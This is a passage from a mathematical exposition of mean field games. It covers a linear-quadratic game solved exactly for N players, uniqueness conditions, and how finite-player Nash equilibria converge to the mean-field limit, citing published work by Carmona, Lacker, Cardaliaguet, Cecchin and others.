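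$$dX^i_t=a^i_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW^i_t,\qquad J_i=\mathbb E\int_0^T\Big[\tfrac12(a^i_t)^2+\tfrac12(\bar X_t-X^i_t)^2\Big]dt,$$

where $\bar X_t$ is the average position of all $N$ players, including her. There is no final cost.

*Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (Carmona, Fouque and Sun, 2013) solves a more general version in which the players are banks. A bank's state is the logarithm of its cash reserves, and its action is the rate at which it borrows from a central bank, or lends to it if the rate is negative. The model also has direct lending between banks, an incentive to borrow that a regulator can adjust, a final cost and common noise. Without these features, and with a weight of 1 on the distance from the average, the model becomes the game above.

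### The equilibrium with N players

Suppose every player observes all positions and uses a policy that depends on them. Her best velocity is $-\partial_{x_i}v^i$, so the Nash system is

$$\partial_tv^i+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{j=1}^N\partial^2_{x_j}v^i-\tfrac12(\partial_{x_i}v^i)^2-\sum_{j\ne i}\partial_{x_j}v^j\,\partial_{x_j}v^i+\tfrac12(\bar x-x_i)^2=0,$$

with $v^i(T,\cdot)=0$. The costs suggest trying

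$$v^i=\tfrac{\eta(t)}2(\bar x-x_i)^2+\chi(t).$$

Then $\partial_{x_i}v^i=-(1-\frac1N)\eta(\bar x-x_i)$, and $\partial_{x_j}v^i=\frac{\eta}{N}(\bar x-x_i)$ for every other player $j$. The differences $\bar x-x_j$ sum to zero over all players, so those of the others add up to $-(\bar x-x_i)$. The two products of first derivatives in the equation therefore come to

$$-\Big[\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)^2+\tfrac1N\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)\Big]\eta^2(\bar x-x_i)^2=-\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac1{N^2}\big)\eta^2(\bar x-x_i)^2 .$$

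Every remaining term is either a multiple of $(\bar x-x_i)^2$ or independent of the positions. Matching them gives two ordinary differential equations:

$$\eta'=\big(1-\tfrac1{N^2}\big)\eta^2-1,\qquad \chi'=-\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)\eta,\qquad \eta(T)=\chi(T)=0 .$$

The first is a *Riccati equation*, meaning that its right side is quadratic in the unknown. With $k=\sqrt{1-1/N^2}$, the solutions are

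$$\eta(t)=\frac{\tanh(k(T-t))}{k},\qquad \chi(t)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{N}{N+1}\,\ln\cosh(k(T-t)).$$

Player $i$ moves towards the average with velocity $(1-\frac1N)\eta(t)(\bar x-x_i)$. The factor in front of the distance is the *gain*. It falls to zero as $t$ approaches $T$, because a player who moves near the end has little time left to benefit from being closer to the average. Lacker solves a related game in which only the final distance matters, with cost $\frac\lambda2(\bar X_T-X^i_T)^2$. The gain in that game is $(1-\frac1N)/\big(\frac1\lambda+(1-\frac1{N^2})(T-t)\big)$, which rises as $t$ approaches $T$.

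As $N$ grows, the gain tends to $\tanh(T-t)$. For $T=1$, its values at time 0 are:

| Players | Gain with feedback policies | Difference from the limit | Gain in the open-loop equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.431 |
| 10 | 0.687 | 0.075 | 0.701 |
| 100 | 0.754 | 0.0076 | 0.756 |
| Limit | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |

With ten times as many players, the difference is about ten times smaller, so the error is of order $1/N$. Nearly all of it comes from the factor $1-\frac1N$, since $\eta(0)$ differs from its limit by only about $0.17/N^2$. The factor appears because a player who moves one metre towards the average also moves the average $1/N$ metres in the same direction, so she closes the gap by only $1-\frac1N$ metres.

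The last column shows the *open-loop* equilibrium, in which a player who deviates takes the others' velocities as fixed. With feedback policies, she expects the others to react, because their velocities depend on everyone's position. Carmona and colleagues show that the open-loop assumption replaces $1-\frac1{N^2}$ in the Riccati equation with $1-\frac1N$, so players move a little faster. They move more slowly with feedback policies because someone below the average can do less and let the others come down to her. This matters less as each player's influence on the average shrinks, and *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020) notes that both equilibria converge to the same mean-field equilibrium.

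### From a guess to the mean-field equilibrium

In the limit, the search for an equilibrium starts from a guessed population flow, but the cost depends only on its average $q(t)$. For a player who responds optimally to the guess, the forward-backward equations are

$$dX_t=-Y_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,\qquad dY_t=-(X_t-q(t))\,dt+Z_t\,dW_t,\qquad Y_T=0 .$$

Let $M$ and $y$ be the averages of $X$ and $Y$. The noise averages out, which leaves

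$$M'=-y,\qquad y'=q-M,\qquad y(T)=0 .$$

In equilibrium $M=q$, so $y$ is constant. Since $y$ is zero at time $T$, it is always zero, and the average position stays at its initial value $\bar m$. The equilibrium is unique because every equilibrium must have this average path, and a player's best response to it is unique.

Using each response as the next guess also reaches the equilibrium. Combining the equations gives $M''=M-q$. An error in the guess proportional to $\sin(\pi t/2T)$ is multiplied by $1/(1+\pi^2/4T^2)$ in the response, and errors of other shapes shrink faster. This factor is 0.29 for $T=1$ and 0.976 for $T=10$. The guesses therefore converge for every horizon, unlike those in the two-road game, but they converge slowly when the horizon is long.

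The solution of the HJB equation is

$$u(t,x)=\tfrac12\tanh(T-t)(x-\bar m)^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\ln\cosh(T-t),$$

and players move with velocity $\tanh(T-t)(\bar m-x)$. If they all start at the same point, the Fokker–Planck equation gives a normal distribution with mean $\bar m$ and variance

$$\sigma^2\cosh^2(T-t)\,\big[\tanh T-\tanh(T-t)\big].$$

For $\sigma=T=1$, the players' steering reduces the final variance from 1 to 0.762 and a player's expected cost from 0.25 to $\frac12\ln\cosh1\approx0.217$.

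### Checking the master equation

Replacing the initial average with the current one gives the master function

$$U(t,x,m)=\tfrac12\tanh(T-t)(\bar m-x)^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\ln\cosh(T-t),\qquad \bar m=\int y\,dm(y).$$

Write $h=\tanh(T-t)$, whose time derivative is $h^2-1$. The Hamiltonian is $H=p^2/2$, and the terms of the master equation without common noise are

$$\begin{aligned}
-\partial_tU&=\tfrac12(1-h^2)(\bar m-x)^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}2h,\\
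-\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\Delta_xU&=-\tfrac{\sigma^2}2h,\\
H(x,D_xU)&=\tfrac12h^2(\bar m-x)^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

Both integrals are zero. The intrinsic derivative $D_mU=h(\bar m-x)$ does not depend on the position $y$ of the player who moves, so $\operatorname{div}_yD_mU=0$. The other integral, $h(\bar m-x)\int h(y-\bar m)\,dm(y)$, is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The remaining terms add up to $\frac12(\bar m-x)^2$, which is the crowding cost $F(x,m)$, and $U$ is zero at time $T$ as required.

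Common noise does not change this formula. The extra terms it introduces vanish because shifting the player and the whole population by the same amount leaves $\bar m-x$ unchanged. But the average now moves with the common shocks, so players have to observe it instead of treating it as known from the start.

Common noise can make the banks' average reserve much more likely to fall to the level at which banks default. Lending keeps individual banks closer together but does not reduce this risk, because the controlled movements cancel in the average, as with the particles that drift towards their average. Carmona and colleagues give a formula for the risk. If $\sigma=T=1$ and the default level is 0.7 below the start, the average of ten banks with independent shocks reaches it with a probability of about 3%, and the probability falls exponentially as banks are added. If a quarter of the variance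 of each bank's shocks is common, the probability instead tends to about 16% as banks are added. The model keeps banks in the system after they default, so it does not include the further losses that a failed bank might cause.

The exact value function $v^i$ also shows the effect of the population. Its mixed second derivative is $-(1-\frac1N)\eta/N$ in $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $\eta/N^2$ in the positions of two other players. Both vanish as $N\to\infty$, so *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2025) multiplies such coefficients by $N$ or $N^2$ first to keep the interaction in the limit. Here this gives $-h$ and $h$, which equal $D_xD_mU$ and $D^2_{mm}U$.

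### The planner's policy and the limit policy

A planner who chose one policy for all players in the limit would choose the equilibrium policy. Carmona and colleagues explain that the planner's extra marginal cost vanishes because the costs depend only on a player's distance from the average. Moving the average to the right helps the players to its right as much as it harms those to its left.

With finitely many players, the equilibrium policy differs from the planner's. For every $N$, the planner minimises total cost with the gain $\tanh(T-t)$, as in the limit. A player who moves towards the average also shifts the average slightly towards the rest of the group, which benefits the others. Players in the exact Nash equilibrium ignore this benefit, so they use a smaller gain. With two players, $T=1$ and no noise, each player's cost is about 6% higher in equilibrium than under the planner's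 policy.

If all $N$ players adopt the limit policy, they therefore do better than in equilibrium, but each could gain a little by deviating. In this game, a policy's cost exceeds that of the best response by half the mean squared difference between their velocities, integrated over time. If the players observe the actual average, the velocities differ by order $1/N$, so deviating lowers a player's cost by only order $1/N^2$. If they use the constant average from the limit, they ignore fluctuations of typical size $1/\sqrt N$, and deviating can lower a player's cost by order $1/N$. Huang and Yang (2021), in *Linear quadratic mean field games*, prove a bound of order $1/N$ for a much wider class, with common noise and players who affect their own noise. They observe that earlier estimates for linear-quadratic games usually gave only $1/\sqrt N$.

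### Testing the uniqueness conditions

For two populations with averages $\bar m$ and $\bar m'$, the Lasry–Lions integral is

$$\int\tfrac12\big[(x-\bar m)^2-(x-\bar m')^2\big]\,d(m-m')(x)=-(\bar m-\bar m')^2 .$$

It is negative whenever the averages differ, so the condition fails. A place does become more attractive when the crowd moves towards it. For displacement monotonicity, the marginal cost is $D_xF=x-\bar m$, and the condition becomes

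$$\mathbb E\Big[\big((\xi_1-\mathbb E\xi_1)-(\xi_2-\mathbb E\xi_2)\big)(\xi_1-\xi_2)\Big]=\operatorname{Var}(\xi_1-\xi_2)\ \ge\ 0,$$

which always holds. Ahuja (2014), in *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, names linear-quadratic models as a notable case that the weak monotonicity condition covers and the Lasry–Lions condition does not.

The game has a potential, half the variance of the population, which explains why the two tests disagree. A group entirely at home or entirely at work has zero variance, but a mixture of the two has positive variance, so the potential is not convex along mixtures. Along the displacement from home to work, everyone moves together, so the variance stays zero.

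Some general theorems do not cover even this simple game. *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* requires bounds on the derivatives of the costs that rule out quadratic growth. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* relaxes these bounds for the pair of equations, allowing costs that grow quadratically with a player's position.

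The displacement condition holds with nothing to spare. Suppose each player wants to be at $s$ times the average, so that her running cost is $\frac12(x-s\bar m)^2$ plus the cost of movement. With $\Delta=\xi_1-\xi_2$, the condition requires $\mathbb E[\Delta^2]\ge s(\mathbb E\Delta)^2$ for every pair, which is true only if $s\le1$. For $s=2$, the equilibrium averages satisfy

$$M'=-y,\qquad y'=M,\qquad y(T)=0,$$

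so $M(t)=A\cos(T-t)$ for some constant $A$. If $T=\pi/2$, this is zero at time 0 whatever $A$ is. A population that starts with an average of zero then has infinitely many equilibria, and one that starts with any other average has none.

The ratio of $y$ to $M$ is $-\tan(T-t)$, which solves a Riccati equation and becomes infinite when $\pi/2$ units of time remain. *Linear quadratic mean field games* (2019), an earlier paper with the same main title as Huang and Yang's, shows that the Riccati equations of the finite games have suitably bounded solutions for all large $N$ if and only if one Riccati equation from the limit has a solution on the whole interval $[0,T]$. For $s=2$, the horizon must therefore be shorter than $\pi/2$.

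### Why the formulas are so short

The game is simpler mainly because the distribution matters only through its average. The costs alone do not guarantee this. The average velocity must also depend only on the average position, and it does because each player's velocity is linear in her own position. If players had a maximum speed, those far from the average would all move at that speed. In a lopsided population, the velocities would then not cancel, and the average would drift at a rate that depended on the shape of the distribution.

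The same reduction works for general linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *The Master Equation in Mean Field Theory* (2014) gives an explicit solution that depends on the population only through its total mass and mean. In *Linear quadratic Mean Field Games and Master Equations in Hilbert spaces* (2025), the master function is quadratic in the player's state and the population's mean, and its coefficients come from equations that one can solve in order. The first equation gives the coefficient of the player's own state, and the second uses it to find how her state interacts with the mean.

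The noise strength $\sigma$ appears in the cost but not in the policy, because the second derivatives of a quadratic function do not depend on position. In the opinion game, by contrast, noise changed the number of equilibria. Carmona and colleagues warn that even a small change to their model, such as adding a non-linear term in the average, makes it hopeless to compute the exact equilibrium for $N$ players.

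## What the limit says about finitely many players

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it is informative about games with *N* players. Two kinds of result connect the limit to these games. *Approximation* results show that if *N* players all use a mean-field equilibrium policy, none of them can gain much by deviating. *Convergence* results show that the exact Nash equilibria of the *N*-player games approach a mean-field equilibrium as *N* grows. Cecchin and Pelino (2017), in *Convergence, fluctuations and large deviations for finite state mean field games*, note that approximation results are much more common and easier to obtain.

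An equilibrium of the limit can be nearly an equilibrium for *N* players without being close to an exact one. In one example, the residents of a street can each sweep the pavement without effort, and everyone's cost is minus the share of residents who sweep. With *N* residents, sweeping lowers a resident's own cost by $1/N$ whatever the others do, so everybody sweeps in the only Nash equilibrium. In the limit, one resident has no effect on the share, so every share is an equilibrium, including zero. If *N* residents adopt the policy of never sweeping, each could gain only $1/N$ by deviating, so the policy is nearly an equilibrium for large *N*, even though everybody sweeps in the exact equilibrium.

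### Why the limit policy is nearly an equilibrium

*On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) defines a player's deviation gain as the most she could gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player's deviation gain exceeds $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha^*(t,x)$ be a mean-field equilibrium policy and $\mu$ its population flow. The proof that *N* players who all use $\alpha^*$ are in an ε-Nash equilibrium has three steps.

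The first step is *propagation of chaos*, the tendency of any few players in a large population to become independent as it grows. If everyone uses $\alpha^*$, the players affect one another only through their empirical distribution $\mu^N$. Give each player $i$ an imaginary twin who has the same starting point and the same shocks but faces the limit flow instead:

$$\begin{aligned}dX^i_t&=b\big(X^i_t,\mu^N_t,\alpha^*(t,X^i_t)\big)dt+\sigma\,dW^i_t,\\ dY^i_t&=b\big(Y^i_t,\mu_t,\alpha^*(t,Y^i_t)\big)dt+\sigma\,dW^i_t .\end{aligned}$$

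The twins are independent of one another, and each has law $\mu_t$. Let $\nu^N_t$ be their empirical distribution and $\mathcal W$ the Wasserstein distance. The shocks cancel in $X^i-Y^i$, so if the coefficients and the policy are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to their arguments, then

$$\mathbb E|X^i_t-Y^i_t|\le C\int_0^t\Big(\mathbb E|X^i_s-Y^i_s|+\mathbb E\,\mathcal W(\nu^N_s,\mu_s)\Big)ds .$$

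Grönwall's inequality limits how fast a quantity can grow when its growth rate is at most proportional to its size plus an error. Here it bounds the gap between player and twin by a multiple of the last term, the *sampling error*, which is the distance between *N* independent draws and the distribution they come from.

Next, let player 1 switch to another policy $\beta$. The other players' policies depend only on time and their own states, so they do not respond to her. Her position has weight $1/N$ in the distribution, so her switch changes each of the others' drifts by at most order $1/N$ and the distribution by a similar amount, and she still faces almost exactly the flow $\mu$.

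Finally, write $J(\cdot,\mu)$ for the cost of a policy against the limit flow, $J^N(\alpha^*)$ for her cost in the finite game if she conforms and $J^N(\beta)$ for her cost if she deviates. If $\varepsilon_N$ bounds the errors from the first two steps, then

$$J^N(\alpha^*)\le J(\alpha^*,\mu)+\varepsilon_N\le J(\beta,\mu)+\varepsilon_N\le J^N(\beta)+2\varepsilon_N .$$

The middle inequality holds because $\alpha^*$ is optimal against $\mu$. Cecchin and Fischer (2017), in *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games*, use this chain of inequalities for games with finitely many states and obtain an error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

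Guo and Laurière state their discrete-time version for *decentralised* deviations, in which the deviating player also uses only her own state. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit* (Lacker, 2018) allows her to observe every player's state. This helps her little, because the others do not react to her and she learns only how the population differs from $\mu$, and that difference is small.

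### How the error depends on the dimension

The sampling error depends on the number $d$ of coordinates in a player's state. Cardaliaguet and colleagues give its order as $N^{-1/2}$ for $d=1$, $N^{-1/2}\ln N$ for $d=2$ and $N^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$. The error falls slowly in high dimensions because $N$ points scattered in a $d$-dimensional cube are typically about $N^{-1/d}$ apart, so they represent a smooth distribution only down to that scale. Leaving constants aside, a million players give an error of 0.001 in one dimension, 0.1 in six and 0.25 in ten. Halving the error in six dimensions requires 64 times as many players.

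Many games avoid this problem. If costs and dynamics depend on the distribution only through a few averages, such as a price or a mean speed, the error in those averages is of order $1/\sqrt N$ in every dimension. The rate is even faster in some games, such as the linear-quadratic game, where the gain from deviating was of order $1/N$. Other theorems give no rate. *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2016) proves that the limit policy is nearly an equilibrium in discrete-time games over an infinite horizon, but only for a "sufficiently large" number of players.

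Guo and Laurière point out that approximation does not require the finite game to have an exact equilibrium. Approximation is also the practical reason for solving the limit problem, since players can use the resulting policy unchanged.

### Convergence depends on what players observe

Exact equilibria are harder to control because players may react to one another. Suppose the commuters in the two-road game repeat it every weekday without end. They take turns so that a quarter of them use the motorway each day, as the planner would want. They also agree that if anyone uses it out of turn, they will all return to the even split for good. A cheat saves almost ten minutes once and then loses 2.5 minutes a day on average. If the commuters care enough about future mornings, this arrangement is a Nash equilibrium whether there are a thousand players or a million. The average journey stays at 37.5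 minutes and does not approach the 40 minutes of the mean-field equilibrium as the number of players grows. In the limit the threat cannot work, because one driver does not change the distribution and so nobody would notice her cheating.

The arrangement requires commuters to see who is on the motorway. It would be impossible with open-loop strategies like those in the linear-quadratic game, because the other commuters would not respond to a deviation. Feedback policies, also called *closed-loop* strategies, allow a response. A deviating player's direct effect on the distribution is still of order $1/N$, but the combined effect of the other $N-1$ players' responses may be much larger.

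Independent noise limits such threats. Let $f$ be an outcome between 0 and 1, such as tomorrow's share of drivers on the motorway, that depends on independent random signals $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$, one from each player. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[f\mid\xi_i]\big)\le\operatorname{Var}(f)\le\tfrac14 ,$$

so the average player's signal accounts for a variance of at most $1/(4N)$. The crowd may follow one particular driver closely, but it cannot follow each of a million drivers closely at once. Lacker builds a convergence proof on an idea of this kind: in an averaged sense, only a few players can be influential at the same time. The commuters' threat avoids this limit because their game has no noise, so a driver out of turn is unmistakable.

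In the linear-quadratic game, open-loop and closed-loop equilibria differed for every *N* but had the same limit. Lacker expects the two limits to agree in general, but mentions a model with singular interactions in which they differ. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in mean field games*, cite games with a finite set of actions in which the mean-field equilibrium is unique but the *N*-player game has several closed-loop equilibria. One sequence of these converges to the mean-field equilibrium and another does not.

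### The proof through the master equation

Convergence of closed-loop equilibria was almost completely open until the 2015 paper by Cardaliaguet and colleagues. The only bound on the value functions $v^i$ of the Nash system that holds for all *N* is on their size, which is not enough to show that they lie in a compact set and then pass to a limit. In particular, no such bound was known for $D_{x_j}v^i$, the effect of player $j$'s position on player $i$'s cost, which is where the players' reactions appear.

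The proof gets around this by starting from the solution $U$ of the master equation, whose derivatives are bounded. Define

$$u^i(t,x_1,\dots,x_N)=U(t,x_i,m^{N,i}),$$

where $m^{N,i}$ is again the empirical distribution of the other players. The informal derivation of the master equation inserted functions of this form into the Nash system and dropped terms of order $1/N$. The proof has to bound those terms. As before, $D_{x_j}u^i=\frac1{N-1}D_mU$ for $j\ne i$, and the second derivatives give

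$$\Delta_{x_j}u^i=\tfrac1{N-1}\operatorname{div}_yD_mU(t,x_i,m^{N,i},x_j)+\tfrac1{(N-1)^2}\operatorname{Tr}D^2_{mm}U(t,x_i,m^{N,i},x_j,x_j).$$

The terms with $\operatorname{div}_yD_mU$ add up exactly to the corresponding integral in the master equation. Two discrepancies remain. There are $N-1$ terms with $D^2_{mm}U$, each of order $1/N^2$, so together they are of order $1/N$. Also, player $j$ bases her velocity on $m^{N,j}$, whereas the master equation evaluated at $m^{N,i}$ uses $m^{N,i}$ for everyone. These two distributions differ only in the position of one player, which again gives an error of order $1/N$. So

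$$-\partial_tu^i-\sum_{j}\Delta_{x_j}u^i+H(x_i,D_{x_i}u^i)+\sum_{j\ne i}D_pH(x_j,D_{x_j}u^j)\cdot D_{x_j}u^i=F(x_i,m^{N,i})+r^i,\qquad |r^i|\le\frac CN .$$

It remains to show that functions which nearly solve the Nash system are close to the exact solution. Cardaliaguet and colleagues let the players follow the exact equilibrium and apply Itô's formula to $(u^i-v^i)^2$ along their paths. On these paths the troublesome terms with $D_{x_j}v^i$ cancel. What is left of the coupling contains $D_{x_j}u^i$, which is at most $C/N$, so the sum over the other players is only an average. The noise contributes the squares of the gradient differences with a favourable sign, and these absorb the remaining gradient terms. Since $u^i$ and $v^i$ agree at time $T$, Grönwall's inequality gives, for players with independent random starting points,

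$$\mathbb E|u^i-v^i|^2\le\frac C{N^2},\qquad \mathbb E\int_0^T|D_{x_i}u^i-D_{x_i}v^i|^2\,dt\le\frac C{N^2}.$$

The costs in the finite game are therefore within order $1/N$ of $U$, and the velocities are within the same order of their limiting values. Cardaliaguet and colleagues call it surprising that a system in which players observe each other individually converges to an equation in which they need to observe only the distribution.

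Players' paths also converge to those of independent limit players, or conditionally independent ones if there is common noise. The proven rate is only $N^{-1/(d+8)}$, which is about 0.25 for a million players in two dimensions. Almost all of this bound comes from a general estimate of the sampling error over the whole time interval, so the true error may be much smaller.

The argument uses monotonicity only to ensure that a smooth $U$ exists, and a short horizon would also ensure this. If $U$ develops a shock, the proof fails.

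*The convergence problem in mean field games with Neumann boundary conditions* (Ricciardi, 2022) extends the method to players who bounce off the edges of a bounded region. Cardaliaguet also describes a version for costs that depend on the density at a single point. In the finite game, each player responds to the density averaged over a small window that shrinks as *N* grows. The equilibrium costs converge to the solution of the HJB and Fokker–Planck equations if the window shrinks slowly enough. On a one-dimensional road, its width must shrink more slowly than $N^{-1/6}$, which for a million drivers is a tenth of the road.

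### The proof through compactness

A second method needs no master equation and allows several equilibria. Markus Fischer and Lacker developed it for open-loop strategies, and Lacker's 2018 paper extended it to closed-loop strategies. It works with the population flows $\mu^N$ instead of the value functions. If drifts are bounded, players cannot move arbitrarily fast, so the random flows $\mu^N$ have a subsequence that converges in distribution. The next step is to show that the limit is an equilibrium. If a player had a better response to the limit flow, a player in the finite game could gain by using nearly the same response, contradicting the assumption that the finite game was in equilibrium. This step requires that the player's deviation not disturb the flow, so with closed-loop strategies it relies on few players being influential at once.

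The limits are *weak* mean-field equilibria, which differ from ordinary ones in three ways:

- The flow may be random, even without common noise.
- A player's action may depend on the history of the flow as well as on her own state.
- At each time, the population distribution must equal the law of her state given that history.

Randomness can survive in the limit because small chance differences may decide which equilibrium a large population follows. In the opinion game, a population that starts with an average of zero might go left or right with equal probability. But a weak equilibrium isn't always a random choice between ordinary ones. Suppose nobody can tell until noon which of two ways the crowd will go. Until then, the best policy takes both possibilities into account, and it may not be optimal against either flow. Lacker notes that this cannot happen in games with a single move.

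*A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games* (Lacker, 2014) shows that, for open-loop strategies, the weak equilibria are exactly the limits of approximate Nash equilibria. For closed-loop strategies, every limit of approximate equilibria is a weak equilibrium, and every ordinary equilibrium is such a limit, but Lacker left open whether every weak equilibrium is one too. If Lasry–Lions monotonicity and some convexity conditions make the equilibrium unique, the population flows of the finite games converge to it.

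Compactness arguments give no rate of convergence, whereas the master equation gives explicit error bounds and the limits of the players' costs. However, Lacker's theorem, which uses compactness, covers games with several equilibria, strategies that depend on the whole past, and players who are only approximately optimal. It requires bounded, continuous coefficients and independent noise for each player, but no derivatives with respect to the distribution.

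### A game with two states and three equilibria

Compactness does not determine which of several equilibria the finite games approach. Cecchin, Dai Pra, Fischer and Pelino answered this question for a game in which each player is in state $+1$ or $-1$. A player chooses the rate $a$ at which she switches state, at a cost of $a^2/2$ per unit of time. Her final cost is $-mx$, where $x$ is her state and $m$ is the average state of the others, so she wants to end up in the majority.

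If players forecast a final average of $M$, the HJB equation implies that those in the state they expect to be in the minority leave it at the rate

$$\frac{2|M|}{1+|M|(T-t)} .$$

Players in the other state stay there. Matching the forecast to the outcome gives a cubic equation for $M$. For $T=2$ and an initial average of $m_0$ it is simply

$$4M^3-3M=m_0 .$$

If 60% of the players start in state $+1$, then $m_0=0.2$ and there are three equilibria:

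| Final average | Final share in state +1 | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 95% | −0.238 |
| −0.067 | 47% | 0.006 |
| −0.831 | 8% | −0.111 |

The *N*-player game has only one closed-loop equilibrium, and as *N* increases it approaches the first row, where the initial majority grows. This happens because, in the exact equilibrium for every *N*, a player who agrees with the majority of the others never switches. Players move only from the minority to the majority, so the population cannot cross the even split.

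The master equation of this game has several weak solutions once $T>\frac12$. The finite games select one that jumps at the even split and is smooth everywhere else. Since the population never crosses the jump, Cecchin and colleagues can apply the proof through the master equation on each side of it. The costs converge with an error of order $1/N$ and the paths with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The constants in both errors grow without bound as the starting distribution approaches an even split. In simulations that start from an exactly even split, the population goes each way half the time, but Cecchin and colleagues did not prove this.

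The other two equilibria still provide approximate Nash equilibria. If a large population follows the policy that leads to a final share of 8%, each player can gain almost nothing by deviating, even though no exact equilibrium of a large finite game behaves this way. This weakens the selection result as a prediction, because the result describes players who compute the exact equilibrium and observe everyone. People who expect the minority to win would have little reason to change their plans.

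### Which equilibrium do finite games select?

The selected equilibrium also has the lowest potential, as the table shows. A natural conjecture is that this holds for potential games in general. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, report that it had previously been proved only in two one-dimensional examples, including the two-state game. They prove the conjecture for open-loop equilibria in a class of games where each player has linear dynamics and wants to be near a target that depends, possibly non-linearly, on the population average.

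Their proof averages the forward-backward equations of the *N* players. Because the dynamics are linear, this gives a closed system for the average position, which is also the set of optimality conditions for a single planner's problem. The average of the *N* players in equilibrium therefore minimises a cost, although no player is trying to minimise it. As *N* grows, this cost approaches the potential of the mean-field game. For almost every initial average, the potential has only one minimiser, and the finite games converge to it. If there are several minimisers and the game is symmetric, as in their examples, the limit is one of them, chosen at random with equal probabilities.

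Cecchin and Dianetti add that the same method works when the cost is a player's position times a function of the average. The second version of the opinion game has such a cost, so with open-loop strategies, a large finite population whose average starts slightly to the right goes right in its exact equilibrium. This is the outcome expected from both the potential and vanishing common noise.

For other games the question is largely open, and the answer may be more complicated. Cecchin and colleagues describe work by Nutz, San Martin and Tan on a game in which players decide when to stop. Some of its mean-field equilibria are always limits of finite-player equilibria, some may be, and some never are.

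### Fluctuations and rates of convergence

A smooth $U$ also describes how a finite population fluctuates around the limit flow. The exact equilibrium differs by order $1/N$ from the paths of players who all use the policy given by $U$. This difference is much smaller than the random fluctuations, which are of order $1/\sqrt N$, so known theorems for particle systems carry over to the equilibrium. For finitely many states, Cecchin and Pelino prove a *central limit theorem*, which says that $\sqrt N(\mu^N_t-\mu_t)$ approaches a normal distribution. They also prove a *large deviation principle*, which gives the exponential rate at which the probability of a large departure from $\mu$ falls as $N$ grows. Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan prove similar results for players who move with Brownian noise.

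Recent papers give convergence rates for displacement monotone games, and the uniqueness proof for these games suggests where the rates come from. Suppose we pair each of the *N* players with an independent player from the limit who has the same starting point and shocks, and follow the average product of the differences in position and in marginal cost. With open-loop strategies, the uniqueness argument still applies except for two errors, the sampling error and a term of order $1/N$ from each player's own effect on the distribution. Monotonicity then bounds the difference between the two sets of paths by these errors over any horizon, without a master equation.

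*Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone mean field games with controlled volatility* covers games with common noise in which players also control their own noise. Jackson and Mészáros (2025), in *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of Controls*, treat games in which players respond to one another's actions, such as producers facing a common price. They first prove convergence for open-loop equilibria, then bound the derivatives of the *N*-player value functions sharply enough to show that closed-loop equilibria stay close to open-loop ones. Their theorem does not require separable Hamiltonians.

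### Long horizons and exponentially large populations

The constants in all these estimates may depend on the horizon, because Grönwall's inequality allows errors to grow exponentially over time. Errors can actually grow this way. Suppose players are in one of two states, and any small imbalance between the states doubles at each step. In the limit, the split starts even and stays even. But a million players who each start in a random state have a typical imbalance of 0.001, which grows to about 1 after ten steps, making a policy computed for an even split useless.

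Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove upper and lower bounds for discrete-time games with rewards between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps. They measure *exploitability*, the most a single player could gain by deviating from a policy that everyone else follows. If one step can magnify the difference between two population distributions by at most a factor $L$, the exploitability of the limit policy is at most of order

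$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}.$$

For $L=1$ the last fraction equals $H$, so the bound grows only as $H^3$. For $L=2$ the fraction equals $2^H-1$. Yardim and colleagues show that exponential growth in $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case. In some games with Lipschitz rewards and transitions, exploitability is proportional to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$. With fewer players, a player who deviates gains a fixed amount per step on average, which is as bad as possible up to a constant. For $H=40$, $2^H$ is about a trillion, which is more than any human population.

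The same problem appears in games without a final time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma<1$. When the equilibrium distribution stays constant over time, Yardim and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$ if the population dynamics never magnify differences between distributions. Without that condition, the error in some games is at least of order $N^{\log_2\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this lower bound falls by half only when the population grows by a factor of about $6\times10^{20}$.

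These are worst cases, and the condition on $L$ helps identify games that avoid them. If the crowd affects rewards but not the probabilities of moving between states, two populations that follow the same policy never move further apart, so $L\le1$. Traffic lacks this protection because congestion changes how fast people move. A modeller can test a particular game by simulating *N* players under the limit policy and checking whether their distribution stays close to the predicted flow.

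### Large players and networks

Other failures do not depend on the horizon, and adding more small players does not fix them. If one company operates a fifth of the cars on a road, its decisions can shift a fifth of the distribution, however many other drivers there are. The model has to treat such a major player separately from the small players, who form a mean field that responds to it. Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta have studied convergence for games with a major player.

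Networks break the assumption of anonymity. If a person's choice of messaging service depends on what her ten closest friends use, the relevant average is over ten people. Its random error is of order $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.3, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. Any friend who switches also changes that average by a tenth, and so has reason to anticipate how others will react. Even when everyone has thousands of contacts, different groups may face different averages, in which case a single population distribution can't describe what each player faces.

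## Continuous time and a known model: two separate assumptions

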